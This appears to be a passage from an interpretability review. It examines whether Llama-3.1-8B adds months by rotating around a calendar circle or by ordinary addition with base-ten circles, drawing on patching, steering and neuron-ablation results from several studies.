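*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these algorithms Llama-3.1-8B uses. It asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to 24 months.

| Questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adding 1 to 12 months | 82% |
| Adding 13 to 24 months | 49% |
| Answer falls in the same year | 100% |
| Answer falls in a later year | 55% |

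The gap in accuracy suggests that the model is not rotating around a circle, but the gap alone can't establish this. A circle has no beginning or end, so a model that rotated around it should find the step from December to January no harder than any other. However, 78 of the 144 questions that Engels and colleagues asked also ran past December, and Llama 3 8B missed at most one of them, so the gap must depend on the wording of the questions or the version of the model.

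Feucht and colleagues then looked for the layer where the addition happens. They used distributed alignment search to find directions at the final token that held the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month between two questions had the predicted effect 93% of the time, and swapping the number had it 98% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time. The model therefore appears to combine the starting month and the number in that MLP.

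If it did so by rotating around the calendar circle, the answer should lie on such a circle immediately afterwards. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one at the final token until layers 22 to 25. But they searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle in directions with less variance.

Patching provided stronger evidence. August is the eighth month, so a model that adds ordinary numbers to find the month six months after August would compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues took the activations that held the answer to a months question and patched them into a prompt such as "3 + 5 =". More than 60% of the time, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar sums never need a hundreds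 digit, so the model leaves it unspecified.

This test separates the two explanations because 9 and 21 both stand for September. They are the same point on a calendar circle, so a model that had rotated to September would represent them identically. After patching, the model gave different numbers for the two. It sometimes held the correct sum even when it had output the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30.

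Feucht and colleagues also patched in the other direction. When they patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, the model tended to answer "February". Across such sums, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary months questions correctly.

### Circles that count in tens

Llama-3.1-8B does use circles to add, but not the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found that the model represents a total by its position on several circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. With the same probes, they found these circles when the model was given questions about months, weekdays and hours.

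These three circles specify only the last digit of the sum, so 14 has the same position as 4 on all of them, although 14 means February and 4 means April. Telling them apart requires a longer period, and Feucht and colleagues also used periods of 20 and 50 when they changed the answers to questions about months.

To do this, they moved the activations to the positions for a different sum. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across many questions, the answers changed to match the new sum.

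But Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size. They acknowledge that these circles may therefore not be enough to control the rest of the computation. The results also varied by question, with the method working well for "seven months after January" but mostly failing for "three months after January". The patching results are more convincing because patching used activations the model had produced itself.

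Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, that write to the directions holding the sum. Each responds periodically to the sum, and those with the same period work together. The researchers tested them by setting neurons to zero.

| Neurons left working in the layer 18 MLP | Adding 1 to 12 months | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 95% |
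| Only the 28 | 78% | 86% |
| All except the 28 | 37% | 24% |
| Guessing | 8% | 0.5% |

Feucht and colleagues chose the cut-off of 28 neurons by eye from the results for ordinary addition, so the exact number has no special significance. The ablations are an independent test of that choice. Removing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered accuracy on months by only 3 percentage points, so removing 28 neurons picked at random would probably have had little effect.

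The evidence for weekdays is weaker because they have no standard numbering. Patching from weekday questions gave sums that were consistently 4 too high, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 when they patched in the other direction. For the steering experiment, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. They call this part of the work messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. January is always month 1, so the results for months needed no such adjustment.

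### The circle near the output

A calendar circle does appear at the final token in later layers, and changing the activations there affects the answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 28 for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. Moving the activation along this curve took the model's answers through the months in order, while moving it in a straight line made them jump between non-adjacent months.

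Part of this result follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the curve. Between January and March, the curve has to pass through the average activation for February, where we would expect the model to answer "February". The experiment supports the claim that the model uses these activations to choose its answer, but it does not show that the points between two months mean anything.

Engels and colleagues had found a hint that points between weekdays have meaning. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" before "on Monday" moved Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar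 size.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these small shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday halfway towards its neighbour on the circle. The predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. An equally large change along the difference between early and late times moved the prediction by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous scale of time, but they do not regard the circular arrangement itself as spurious.

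### What holds at each step

Whether the four claims hold depends on the stage of the calculation.

| Step | Circle present? | Due to training? | Used? | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the starting month | Yes | Yes, probably through word statistics | Yes, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | The position identifies the month |
| Adding, at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B | Not found | Does not apply | No evidence that it is | Ordinary addition, with circles that count in tens |
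| Giving the answer, from about layer 22 | Yes | Probably | Yes, near the output | Unknown |

There is therefore good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, but it probably does not add months by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models add the same way, and they did not study how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 into February.

The most direct remaining check would be to repeat the patching between sums and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues showed that this model uses the circle, but they didn't show how it adds. Researchers could also test questions that require counting backwards, or that ask how many months separate July from September. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, so the spaces between months need the same tests.

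A more compute-intensive experiment would train language models on text with altered seasonal patterns. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics only for word embeddings, which cannot answer questions. If a language model trained on altered text had no circle but still answered that six months after August is February, the circle would be unnecessary even for reading the month. If the model had no circle and also answered incorrectly, the experiment would need another control, because the model might also have learned less about the calendar from the altered text.
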